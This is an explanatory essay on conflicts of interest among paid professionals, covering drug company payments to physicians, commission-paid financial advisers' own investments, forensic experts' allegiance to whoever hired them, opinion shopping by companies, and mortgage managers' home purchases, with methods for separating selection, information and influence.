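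The effect disappears within a year, which is another reason to doubt that visits mainly provide information. A physician who learns that one drug prevents more strokes than another should still know it a year later, unless newer evidence has overturned it. Physicians do forget things, but an effect this brief looks more like the effect of advertising.

### What physicians know about their own prescribing

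Prescribing data show only what physicians do, so researchers have to infer what they believe. A physician who prescribes more Xarelto after a lunch may have learned something true or accepted a one-sided account of the evidence. The physician may also remember the drug's name more easily, feel grateful, or be knowingly returning a favour. Any of these would produce the same increase.

Most lunches are unlikely to be a deliberate exchange for prescriptions. The median food payment in Agha and Zeltzer's data was worth less than $15, and a physician who eats one lunch has no reputation at stake in the drug's success. In their 2018 version, Grennan and his co-authors found that expensive meals had no greater effect than cheap ones, although physicians who were selling their prescriptions would presumably want more expensive meals in return. Large fees are more suspicious, because some recipients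 earn tens of thousands of dollars over several years. Novartis paid nearly $700 million to settle a whistleblower suit alleging that its payments to physicians violated the federal anti-kickback law.

The studies also cannot separate the effect of the food from that of the visit. Carey, Lieber and Miller calculate from work by Shapiro that one sales visit, with or without a payment, increased prescribing of the antipsychotic Seroquel by about 14 percent over the following year. Friendly contact with a company may therefore affect prescribing even without a payment, just as agents on a fixed fee favoured their own clients in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments. But representatives also bring sales arguments and samples, so the Seroquel result does not show that loyalty caused the increase.

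Even a physician who looked for the effect would struggle to see it. Carey and her co-authors found 0.029 extra patients per month on the promoted drug in the first six months. Their data covered a fifth of Part D patients, and Part D accounts for about 30 percent of American spending on retail prescriptions. If other patients responded in the same way, the effect on a whole practice would be

0.029 × 5 × (10/3) ≈ 0.5 patients.

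That is one extra patient for every two physicians, too small a change for any physician to notice in their own practice. Companies can measure it because they have records from thousands of practices. A physician who denies being influenced may therefore be sincere, and the lack of a detectable effect among the least responsive cardiologists suggests that some who deny it are right. But companies concentrate their meals on physicians who do respond, so a physician who sees many representatives has less reason than most to assume they are immune.

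Physicians tend to think that promotion affects their colleagues more than themselves. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, surveyed 105 trainee physicians in internal medicine at an American university. Sixty-one percent said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought the same of other physicians. In a later survey of American obstetricians and gynaecologists, *Interactions of Doctors with the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Morgan and colleagues, 2006), a third thought that accepting free samples would probably influence their own prescribing. Respondents also considered the average doctor more susceptible than themselves.

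If the trainees were typical of physicians, they cannot have been right about both themselves and other physicians. The surveys do not show which judgment was wrong, and respondents may have been more willing to criticise colleagues than to admit a weakness. Still, the answers fit the claim by Chugh and her co-authors that people recognise conflicts of interest in others but miss their own.

Physicians can also find reasons to believe they deserve gifts. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2010, Sah and Loewenstein asked 301 American trainee physicians whether it was acceptable to take gifts from industry. Among those who answered this question first, 22 percent said it was. Among those first asked about the sacrifices they had made for their training, such as long hours and debt, 48 percent said so. A third group answered the same questions about sacrifices and also considered whether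 stagnant salaries and rising debt could justify accepting gifts. Most rejected that argument, but 60 percent then said that gifts were acceptable.

An excuse can apparently make a gift seem more acceptable even to people who reject the excuse. Most of the trainees had just rejected the argument that seemed to sway them, so they may not have noticed its influence. But the trial measured their opinions about gifts right after the questions, and some may have taken the questions as a hint about what the researchers considered reasonable. The trial did not test whether the effect lasted, or whether trainees who accepted gifts would prescribe differently.

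## Financial advisers who follow their own costly advice

Financial advisers invest their own savings, so researchers with access to their accounts can check whether they buy what they recommend. Prescribing data reveal little about what physicians believe, because physicians rarely take the drugs they prescribe. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared advisers' investments with their clients', using records from two Canadian firms that sell mutual funds. Advisers mostly bought the same kinds of expensive funds as their clients and did about as badly.

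Most of these funds were actively managed, meaning their managers pick investments they expect to beat the market. An index fund, or passive fund, holds whatever is in a market index and usually costs much less. Academic researchers largely agree that ordinary investors do better with index funds, but many advisers disagree.

### How commissions reward costly funds and switching

Many advisers do not charge their clients directly. The fund company pays them a commission and recovers the money through the management expense ratio, a percentage of the client's savings that it deducts every year. A fund that charges 0.5 percent a year cannot pay an adviser 1 percent a year, so the cheapest funds can pay advisers little.

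*Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier draft by the same three researchers, describes the two most common arrangements. When a client buys a "back-end load" fund, the fund company pays the adviser about 5 percent of the purchase immediately and 0.5 percent a year after that. The client pays no entry fee but owes a penalty for selling within seven years. The penalty starts at about 5 percent and shrinks each year. With a "front-end load" fund, the client can sell at any time without penalty, and the fund company pays the adviser about 1 percent a year. The client may also owe the adviser an entry fee, but the two often negotiate it down to zero.

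Suppose a client has held $10,000 in a back-end load fund for seven years and its value has stayed the same. The penalty has expired, and the adviser now has three options.

| Adviser's choice after year seven | Commission over the next seven years |
|---|---|
| Leave the client in the fund | 7 × $50 = $350 |
| Move the client to a front-end load fund with no entry fee | 7 × $100 = $700 |
| Move the client to another back-end load fund | $500 + 7 × $50 = $850 |

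The adviser's firm takes roughly a fifth of these sums. Either switch pays the adviser at least twice as much as leaving the client in the old fund, even if the new fund is no better.

### The same kinds of funds in both accounts

Linnainmaa and colleagues' 2018 draft uses data from 1999 to 2013 on 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who had personal accounts at their own firm. The advisers could recommend any company's funds. Canadian law required them to deal fairly and honestly with clients, but not to put clients' interests first. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser chose to share it.

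In the published version, the average expense ratio was 2.44 percent for advisers' funds and 2.35 percent for clients'. The 2018 draft compares the two groups in more detail.

| Measure | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in actively managed funds | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Fee rank among similar funds (100 = most expensive) | 43 | 46 |
| Rank of funds by return in the year before purchase (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
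| Yearly turnover in ordinary, non-retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return compared with benchmarks, after all fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The last row shows what economists call alpha. The researchers estimated it with the equation

r(t) − f(t) = α + Σ β(k) × F(k,t) + e(t).

Here r is the portfolio's return in month t, f is the return on safe government bills, and each F is the return on a benchmark, such as the Canadian share market. Each β measures how closely the portfolio follows that benchmark, and e is the unexplained variation. A negative α means the portfolio earned less than a mix of benchmarks with the same risks.

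Advisers also earned commissions on their own purchases, which added about two thirds of a percentage point to their yearly return. Without the commissions, they would have done worse than their clients. Even with them, they trailed the benchmarks by 3 percent a year, so the commissions gave them little reason to buy funds they knew were poor. Linnainmaa and colleagues contrast the advisers with pharmacists and chefs, who are more likely to buy cheaper store-brand versions than national brands.

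Advisers also influenced what their clients bought. When an adviser died, retired or quit, the firm usually passed the whole client list to one colleague. Before the change, about 1 percent of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by the future adviser. Afterwards, the share was more than four times as high.

However, advisers' trading habits only weakly resembled those of their clients, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.31 in the published study, depending on the habit. Nearly three quarters of clients' purchases were of funds that their adviser neither bought nor held at the time. But these funds cost about the same as the funds that advisers and clients had in common, so advisers were not keeping cheaper funds for themselves. Chris Robinson, a finance professor quoted in Morningstar's *Is it unethical to be incompetent*, thinks the study should claim only that a significant number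 of advisers have misguided beliefs and invest accordingly. That is fair, because a small average difference could conceal some advisers who exploit their clients.

Clients recorded as having high financial knowledge bought slightly more expensive funds than other clients. If advisers mainly exploited naive clients, the least knowledgeable should have bought the most expensive funds. But the forms counted people as knowledgeable if they followed the markets closely, and people can do that without knowing that fees matter. In a laboratory study described by Schoar (2025) in *Financial Advice*, people who already favoured passive investing tended to know more about finance.

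Clients may also be paying for something other than returns. Previtero and Xing (*Beyond Performance*, 2025) studied about 3,000 Canadian advisers and found that their revenue depended on how many clients and types of account they handled, not on investment performance. Only 8.8 percent of clients left each year, which implies an average stay of about 11 years. Previtero and Xing conclude that clients value help with retirement plans, taxes and budgets, though they do not test whether the price is fair. At the median account size of C$23,500, an extra 1 percent a year costs C$235. Planning help at that price could explain why clients stay, but not why advisers buy expensive funds for themselves, since they can do their own planning.

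### Ruling out window dressing

Advisers might hold expensive funds only so they can tell clients they own the same ones. Linnainmaa and colleagues call this window dressing. An adviser with a small portfolio and many clients could lose a little on the funds and earn much more in commissions. Some might also buy the funds to avoid the discomfort of recommending one thing and doing another.

In the 2018 draft, advisers with larger portfolios relative to their clients' money resembled their clients more. For the habit of buying funds that had recently done well, the correlation between adviser and clients was 0.11 among advisers with the smallest relative portfolios and 0.36 among those with the largest. If the advisers were window dressing, those with larger portfolios should have imitated their clients less, because it would have cost them more.

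Advisers also bought funds that no client owned, and these had higher fees, higher past returns and more risk that diversification could have removed. An adviser who was only keeping up appearances would have had no reason to buy them. Advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more each year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

The most direct test follows advisers after they leave the industry, when they no longer have clients to impress. The researchers observed more than 400 former advisers, though some comparisons include fewer than 200. These people still had 98.6 percent of their money in actively managed funds, compared with 99.5 percent before they left. Their funds ranked 46th out of 100 for fees among similar funds both before and after. Their turnover rose from 35 to 53 percent a year, so they weren't just neglecting old investments. Their average expense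 ratio fell by about 0.15 percentage points, but the draft attributes this to a shift towards bonds.

### What advisers bought before they became advisers

Former advisers' investment choices are good evidence that they believed their own advice. But twenty years of earning commissions could have created that belief, and it could persist after the commissions stop. To test this, researchers need to know how advisers invested before they earned commissions.

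The 2018 draft compares the investments of people who had accounts at the firm before and after they became advisers there, with a sample of 135 to 211 depending on the measure. Before becoming advisers, they already had about 99 percent of their money in active funds. Their average fee rank differed by only 1.6 points between the two periods, which could easily be due to chance. Among all new advisers, the fees on their own funds showed no clear trend over the first ten years of advising, though they should have risen if commissions had gradually changed the advisers' beliefs.

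The average expense ratio changed by a statistically significant 0.13 percentage points when people became advisers, but the draft's text and table report the change in opposite directions. If the ratio rose, commissions may have had a small effect.

The comparison is also limited in a more basic way, because these people were already clients or employees of the firm before they became advisers and so had already been exposed to the industry. A client who learned to like active funds from a commission-paid adviser, and later took up the same job, would look just like someone who had reached that view independently. Index funds also had only 1.5 percent of the Canadian market, so it is not surprising that future advisers owned few of them. The evidence counts against the idea that earning commissions created the belief in active funds, but commissions may still have helped to spread it. Linnainmaa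 and colleagues' 2016 draft suggests that people who believe in active management are also more likely to choose the job.

Experience would not quickly correct such a belief. For the average adviser, returns varied by about 7.4 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to the Canadian market. Averaged over T years, this noise shrinks to 7.4/√T. A yearly shortfall of 3 points would be twice as large as the noise, a common standard for statistical significance, only after

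T = (2 × 7.4 / 3)² ≈ 24 years.

An adviser could therefore lose money for most of a career without being able to tell the loss from bad luck. The fees were known and made up most of the shortfall, but an adviser could always hope that the managers would earn them back.

Advisers' sincere mistakes can still cost their clients money. Clients whose advisers had personal returns in the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points less each year than clients of advisers in the top tenth. Clients did not favor the better advisers. Advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues.

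### Trades timed to the end of the penalty

The 2015 draft also reports trades that sincere belief does not easily explain. In most months, clients sold between 1 and 2 percent of the back-end load funds they still held. The rate jumped in month 84, when the seven-year penalty expired.

Clients who sold in that month were probably not just waiting to get their money out, because they bought another fund 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent in other months. The new fund was of the same type as the old one in 87.6 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent in other months. Clients therefore ended up with much the same investment, while the adviser could earn a new commission or a higher one.

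Only 17.7 percent of these switches went into another back-end load fund. Advisers mostly chose front-end load funds, which doubled their yearly commission but did not lock clients in again. Such a switch usually cost clients little apart from a possible tax bill, so some advisers may have found it easy to excuse. But the timing suggests that advisers who believed in their funds could also watch their own pay closely.

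When advisers bought the same fund as a client, they chose the same commission arrangement only 45 percent of the time. This isn't necessarily evidence of bad faith, because an adviser who buys a front-end load fund owes no entry fee to anyone else.

The 2015 draft concluded that beliefs mattered more than conflicts of interest. Differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4 percent of the variation in how much their clients chased past returns. Adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2 percent. But all these advisers earned commissions, so the comparison cannot detect an effect that commissions had on all of them alike. The studies of auditors' consulting fees have the same limitation.

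The researchers are cautious about dismissing conflicts of interest. They write in the 2018 draft that conflicts may be decisive for some advisers, and that other firms and countries may differ. They add that a firm with a conflict could hire people who sincerely favour expensive funds.

The finance industry also had a stake in the study, which implies that banning commissions would help clients less than regulators hope. According to the published disclosures, five financial institutions gave data and C$55,000 in research support to Previtero's university. Linnainmaa was a partner at one investment manager and a consultant to another, and stated that no third party had a right to review the paper. The results are unflattering to the industry, and nothing suggests that the funding changed them. But the paper's emphasis changed between versions. The 2015 abstract said that conflicts of interest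 matter and mentioned the self-serving trades. The 2018 draft no longer included the analysis of those trades, and the 2021 abstract mentions neither the trades nor conflicts of interest. These changes may have ordinary explanations, such as the reduction of the sample from three firms to two.

### When advisers seem to know better

The case for active funds is debatable and takes years to test, so advisers can easily be biased toward them without knowing it. Conscious bias is easier to suspect when professionals treat their own property differently from a client's, or sell something plainly worse than the alternative.

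Estate agents are the best-known example. Suppose an agent keeps 2 percent of the sale price, and waiting a month would probably raise the price of a house by $8,000. The owner would gain $7,840 and the agent only $160, so the agent has good reason to recommend a quick sale. Levitt and Syverson found in 2008 that agents kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more. If the homes were comparable, the agents apparently knew that waiting could bring a higher price.

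Agents' own homes may not have been comparable to the other homes, since agents may simply have prepared theirs better before selling. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) initially found that agents in Atlanta and Phoenix sold their own homes for 3 to 4 percent more, much as Levitt and Syverson had. They then used software to find about 600 informative words and phrases in each city's listings, covering details such as new paint and appliances. After they accounted for these, the difference fell to 1.7 percent in Phoenix and was no longer significant in Atlanta. However, according to the University of Georgia's *Who you bargain against can impact your home price*, Hayunga and Munneke found that agents still made about 3.4 percent more than the average homeowner after adjusting for financing, occupancy and time on the market.

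A different conflict arises when agents sell a client's home and their own at the same time. Waller (2017) found that these clients' homes took 30 to 46 percent longer to sell and fetched 1.8 percent less. Here the client's home sold too slowly rather than too quickly, but the timing suited the agent in both cases. None of these studies measured what agents believed, and some agents may have thought their advice was good.

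Insurance provides a clearer test when one product is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. No opinion about the future of the market can justify selling a dominated product. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar as evidence that commission-paid life insurance agents in India sold such products. In Gneezy and colleagues' laboratory study, advisers did not give biased advice when they had no way to justify it, so the Indian agents may have been less scrupulous than those advisers or had more to gain. They may also not have understood the products. Knowing what insurance the agents bought for their own families would help distinguish between these explanations.

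Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2012) sent people posing as clients to financial advisers. The advisers encouraged them to chase past returns and recommended expensive, actively managed funds, even to those who arrived with cheap, well-diversified portfolios. This was bad advice for those clients, and many advisers would have earned a commission if the clients had followed it. But the Canadian advisers gave similar advice and followed it themselves, so researchers cannot tell from an undercover visit alone whether an adviser believes the recommendation.

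## Telling influence apart from selection

Suppose 100 experts never change their minds, and 30 of them lean towards the defence in a certain kind of case. A defence lawyer who knows their views hires ten of those 30 and gets ten favourable opinions. Only 20 of the other 90 experts, or 22 percent, lean towards the defence. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 78 percentage points, all of it due to selection, because the fee changed nobody's opinion.

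Most payers probably influence some people as well, and many supply facts along with the money, as drug representatives do. A gap between paid and unpaid judges can therefore combine selection, information and influence:

gap = (A − U) + (B − A) + (P − B).

Here P is the share of paid judges who give a favourable verdict, and U is the share of unpaid judges who do. A is the share of paid judges who would have given a favourable verdict if the payer had never approached them, so A − U is selection. B is the share of paid judges who would have given one if they had learned the payer's facts from someone else and received no payment, so B − A is information. The rest of the difference between P and U is P − B, which is influence.

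If paid professionals favor the payer in 60 percent of their judgments and unpaid professionals do so in 30 percent, the gap is 30 points. If the paid group would have favored the payer 45 percent of the time without the payment or the information that came with it, and 50 percent of the time with the information alone, then selection accounts for 15 points of the gap, information for 5 and influence for 10. Researchers can observe only the 60 and 30 percent rates. Event studies of payments estimate the 45 percent rate from what the same physician prescribed earlier. Random assignment removes selection on average, because chance decides who works for the payer. If both groups also read the same evidence, information should account for little of the gap.

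Information in this sense can be one-sided. A representative can change a physician's mind using only true statements, by describing two favourable trials and leaving out an unfavourable one.

### How payers end up with friendly judges

A company that changes auditors to get a better opinion is opinion shopping. This is hard to detect, because a company in trouble may both change auditors and deserve a bad opinion. Suppose 100 troubled companies switch and 50 still get bad opinions. That number alone doesn't show whether switching helped. If the old auditors would have given 65 bad opinions, switching helped 15 companies.

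Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this problem by estimating two probabilities for each British company:

gain from switching = P(bad opinion if it stays) − P(bad opinion if it switches).

If companies shop for favourable audit opinions, they should switch auditors more often when switching would make a favourable opinion much more likely. British companies did, and comparing the probability of a favourable opinion with and without a switch also helped to predict which American companies dismissed their auditors. But each company either switches or stays, so one of the two probabilities has to be estimated from other companies' experience, which may not predict it well.

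*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies and found successful shopping between audit firms but not between partners in the same firm. An earlier study of China had found it between partners. Competition between audit firms also seems to matter. The Trusted Professional's *Study: More Competition Between Audit Firms Means More Opinion Shopping by Clients* reports that dismissals late in the reporting period were more likely to accompany successful shopping. By then a company probably has a good idea of what its current auditor will say.

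Opinion shopping can produce both selection and influence. Selection occurs when a company replaces a strict auditor with a lenient one, which changes who judges its accounts without changing anyone's mind. Influence occurs when an auditor softens an opinion for fear of dismissal. A count of dismissals misses the auditors who softened their opinions to avoid being dismissed.

Companies may also shop for advice on pay. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* examined large British companies from 2002 to 2008. Executives got larger salary rises in the year their company changed its main pay consultant, and less of their pay depended on shares. Companies that only added consultants did not give larger rises. A board that had already decided to pay more might also want a new consultant, so the change did not necessarily cause the rises.

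Lawyers choose experts in much the same way. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, prosecutors and defence lawyers deliberately look for psychologists they expect to support their side. They can also hire an expert and then decide not to call them to testify if the findings are unhelpful.

Experts do some of the selection themselves by choosing whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in American jurisdictions with the death penalty. Sixty-eight percent would accept death-penalty cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20 percent would accept none. Nine percent would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence. Those who would refuse only the prosecution averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of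 support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 for those who would work for any of the three.

These refusals would make little difference to the experts available to each side. By Neal's figures, the prosecution could choose among 140 psychologists with an average score of 3.33, and the defence among 158 with an average of 3.18. That gap is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the experts who appear for the two sides already differed by much more than that before they were hired, lawyers' choices are a more likely reason than refusals. But the survey asked psychologists what they would do, and some may act differently when a lawyer calls.

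Selection can happen more slowly, through hiring and resignations. A fund company may hire people who already like expensive funds, as some of the Canadian advisers did before they joined. People who stop believing in a product may also leave. Suppose a company hires believers and doubters in equal numbers, but 10 percent of its believers and 30 percent of its doubters leave each year. The staff will settle at 75 percent believers, because out of every 100 employees, 7.5 believers and 7.5 doubters then leave each year, and hiring equal numbers of each replaces them. The rates are invented, but the example shows that a company can end up with mostly believers even if its managers don't prefer them and nobody changes their mind.

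### The same files, scored for opposite sides

Some American states can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end if a court considers them dangerous. Each side usually brings its own expert, and in real cases opposing experts tended to give the same offender scores that favoured whoever had hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that this pattern could come from lawyers' choice of experts, and also from allegiance, where experts drift towards the side that hired them. They argue that only a true experiment can separate the two.

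Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran that experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They offered free training in two risk-assessment instruments to experts who agreed to return and score offenders' files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert came back three weeks later, spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for the prosecution or the defence, and then scored up to four real files for $100 each. The lawyer made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. Only four participants guessed that the researchers had assigned the sides at random and given everyone the same files.

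The instruments differ in how much judgment they require. To score the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), an evaluator must decide, for example, whether an offender is superficially charming. The Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. The table combines results from Pacific Standard and RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013).

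| Result | PCL-R (more subjective) | Static-99R (less subjective) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sides | About 3 points out of 40 in the three main cases | Smaller, in the same direction |
| Cases with a clear effect | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Pairs of opposing experts in which the prosecution's scored higher by more than two standard errors | 29% | 18–20% |

The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without bias. The larger shift on the PCL-R fits the earlier evidence that financial and partisan bias requires some ambiguity.

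Two standard errors on the PCL-R are about six points. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should put the prosecution's expert that far ahead in fewer than 3 percent of pairs, rather than the 29 percent observed. But that comparison exaggerates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35. A rough calculation from the three-point average gap and the 29 percent figure suggests that the prosecution's expert would have been that far ahead in about 13 percent of pairs even if the two sides had agreed on average. Allegiance may therefore have doubled the share of very large gaps, and ordinary disagreement may explain the rest.

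The experiment rules out selection because experts were randomly assigned to a side. It nearly rules out differences in information too, because they all read the same files. A small exception is that the lawyer told experts working for the prosecution that the offenders in its cases were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend, and some experts may have taken that as evidence.

The gap between the two sides' scores measures the effect of working for one side, along with any hope of more work from it. It cannot show the effect of the fee, because experts on both sides earned the same amount. No group worked for the court, so the experiment also cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both.

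Murrie and his co-authors think this influence is stronger in real cases, where experts may deal with the same lawyer for weeks and can seek out different evidence. That is plausible, although real experts also have to defend their scores under cross-examination.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an allegation of child abuse for the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 on average, compared with 27 for those working for the victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. These differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .060). Participants working for the defence put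 significantly more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer (p = .047). The two p-values are close, so the study gives weak support for allegiance on both measures. The lawyers' letters also stressed different evidence, so the information participants received, rather than allegiance, could explain part of any effect.

Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same letters from lawyers. Only one produced the bias. The strength of the evidence in a case may affect whether the bias appears. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study in which allegiance seemed more likely when the evidence was not blatantly flawed.

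### Physicians who respond to payments and those who do not

Huang, Li and Basu (2026), in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, asked whether drug company payments affect some physicians more than others. They used an experiment in which American primary care physicians and cardiologists divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Each made 25 decisions, and the cost of giving the stranger a dollar varied. The researchers then estimated how much each physician valued different divisions, using the formula

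u = [α × s^ρ + (1 − α) × o^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here s is the physician's own payoff and o is the stranger's. The weight on the physician's own payoff is α, which is 1 for someone completely selfish and 0.5 for someone who values both payoffs equally. ρ measures how willing the physician is to accept an unequal split to make the total larger.

Huang and colleagues called physicians altruistic only if their α was below 0.5 by a statistically significant margin. This standard is demanding because a physician who cared equally about themselves and a stranger would count as non-altruistic. Of the 267 physicians in the analysis, 48 (18 percent) met it.

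The researchers linked these results to public records of drug company payments and Medicare prescriptions from 2014 to 2019. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, specialty and type of practice, non-altruistic physicians received $1,775 more a year than altruistic ones. The unadjusted averages were $2,832 for non-altruistic physicians and $1,600 for altruistic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .40). The number of payments is firmer evidence, with non-altruistic physicians receiving about 18 a year and altruistic ones about 8. Altruistic physicians made up 18 percent of the group but received only about 9 percent of the payments.

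Selection can also occur when the people who receive money are the ones most likely to respond to it, which is different from hiring experts who already agree. Companies may seek these people out, or altruistic physicians may turn down more lunches. A study of paid physicians would then correctly measure how payments influenced them but overstate how the same payments would influence other physicians.

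Huang and colleagues then compared prescribing before and after a physician's first recorded payment for a drug. In the full sample, altruistic physicians' prescribing was already rising before the payment, which suggests that companies visited physicians who were becoming keener on the drug. To reduce this problem, they looked only at physician-drug pairs that eventually had a payment, and compared pairs that already had one with pairs that did not yet. A year after the payment, annual spending on the promoted drug was $1,651 higher among non-altruistic physicians and $3,426 lower among altruistic ones.

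The fall in prescribing among altruistic physicians is much less certain than the rise among the others. At most 33 altruistic physicians received any payment, and they contribute only 624 yearly observations to this comparison. When the researchers allowed for trends that might have continued without a payment, the effect on altruistic physicians in the full sample was no longer significant, but the increase among non-altruistic physicians remained. The safest reading is that payments raised prescribing among the non-altruistic majority and had no clear effect on altruistic physicians.

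The study also helps separate information from influence. If a sales visit teaches physicians something useful about a drug, both groups should respond, but if the reward matters, their responses should differ. The responses differed most for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, which have close substitutes. They differed little for heart drugs, which cardiologists prescribed more after a payment whether they were altruistic or not. Many heart drugs have few substitutes and clearer benefits, so Huang and colleagues suggest that the visits conveyed useful information about them. However, an altruistic physician might also respond differently to the same information, for example by giving more weight to what an expensive drug costs the patient.

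### How far the bias is universal or unconscious

The physician study is evidence against the claim that payments influence everyone. But the study's non-altruistic majority includes people who value themselves and a stranger equally, so it is not an unusually selfish group. Many ordinary, decent physicians could therefore be susceptible to payments, even if not all are.

The experiment on forensic experts does not show how common allegiance is. A three-point gap could arise if every expert shifted a little or if half of them shifted twice as much. No expert scored the same file for both sides, so the researchers could not measure any one expert's bias. Scores on the two sides also overlapped widely. According to RSOL Wisconsin, the gap did not come from a handful of extreme scorers, and the researchers found no trait that predicted who was more susceptible. Murrie and his co-authors claim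 an effect only "among some forensic experts".

It is harder to tell whether the bias is unconscious. Physicians who cared less about their own gain responded less to payments, but this fits both a knowing trade of prescriptions for lunches and sincere motivated reasoning. A physician who cares little about a company's hospitality has less reason to trade prescriptions for it, and also less reason to want the company's drug to be the best one. Altruistic physicians may even have cut back after a payment, though that drop is uncertain. If it is real, some may have wanted to avoid looking as if a company had bought them, which would require awareness of the problem.

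The forensic experts had a possible motive to bias their scores knowingly, because the lawyer had hinted at more work, but their later comments fit sincere bias better. When the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, experienced experts named beginners, newcomers named the experienced, and those in the public sector named private practitioners. Experience actually made no difference. But someone who had deliberately shaded a score would have been unlikely to admit it. A bonus for accurate private scores, like the one Moore and colleagues offered their agents, would have been a better test.

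### What remains after the payment stops

Stopping a payment can undo its influence without changing who was selected. In the example with a 30-point gap, this could remove up to the 10 points due to influence. The 15 points due to selection would remain as long as the same people kept making the judgments, because they held those views before anyone paid them. The 5 points due to information might also remain if people remembered what they had learned.

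Influence may outlast the payment. If commissions helped form the Canadian advisers' faith in expensive funds, that faith lasted after the commissions ended. The effect of drug company lunches, however, faded within a year.

Selection can be removed only if someone other than the payer chooses the experts. If the lawyer in the first example still paid the experts but had to take ten of the 100 at random, about three would favour the defence.

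## Employees who judge their own company's products

An employer selects its experts more thoroughly than a lawyer does, because it hires the people who judge its products, promotes some of them and can dismiss the others. An engineer who tests brakes for a car maker and an auditor who checks the company's accounts both have a conflict of interest, but the engineer's is often stronger. An audit firm that loses one client still has others, while the engineer has only one employer and may own shares in it, as many people at AI companies do. The engineer also works every day with colleagues who think the brakes are good.

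Auditors and physicians owe a duty to people other than those who pay them, and professional bodies can punish them for neglecting it. Most employees have no such outside client, so they can easily see loyalty to the company as part of doing the job well. But they usually know the product better than any outsider. When an employee approves a faulty product, the signed approval form doesn't show whether they believed it was sound or doubted it and were afraid to say so.

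### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

Mortgage securitisation means pooling home loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. It helped to inflate American house prices, which doubled across 20 large metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30 percent. Many people later suspected that the staff who built and traded these products had known a crash was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by examining how such staff bought and sold their own homes. A home is usually a large part of a family's wealth, and staff had no bonus to gain from buying one at the wrong time.

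The researchers took 400 mid-level managers, from firms such as Citigroup, Countrywide and Lehman Brothers, from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 equity analysts at similar financial firms who did not cover homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialise in property. Public records showed what each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

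Managers who foresaw the crash could have sold their homes before 2007, but moving is expensive and crashes are hard to time. Cheng and colleagues therefore also checked whether managers had avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive house, which would be a weaker sign that they were worried.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
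|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second homes and moves to dearer homes, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second homes and moves to dearer homes, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second homes and moves to dearer homes, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers showed no more foresight than people with no special knowledge of mortgages. The evidence that they were more optimistic than others is weaker. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005, a clearly significant difference. The gap of 3.7 with the lawyers that year was not significant, and neither gap was significant in 2004 or 2006.

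Cheng and colleagues also calculated how much people had gained or lost by buying and selling homes instead of keeping the ones they owned in 2000. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage products did about 6 points worse than those at firms that invested in them. If the managers at the issuers had known their firms were selling bad products, they should have done better.

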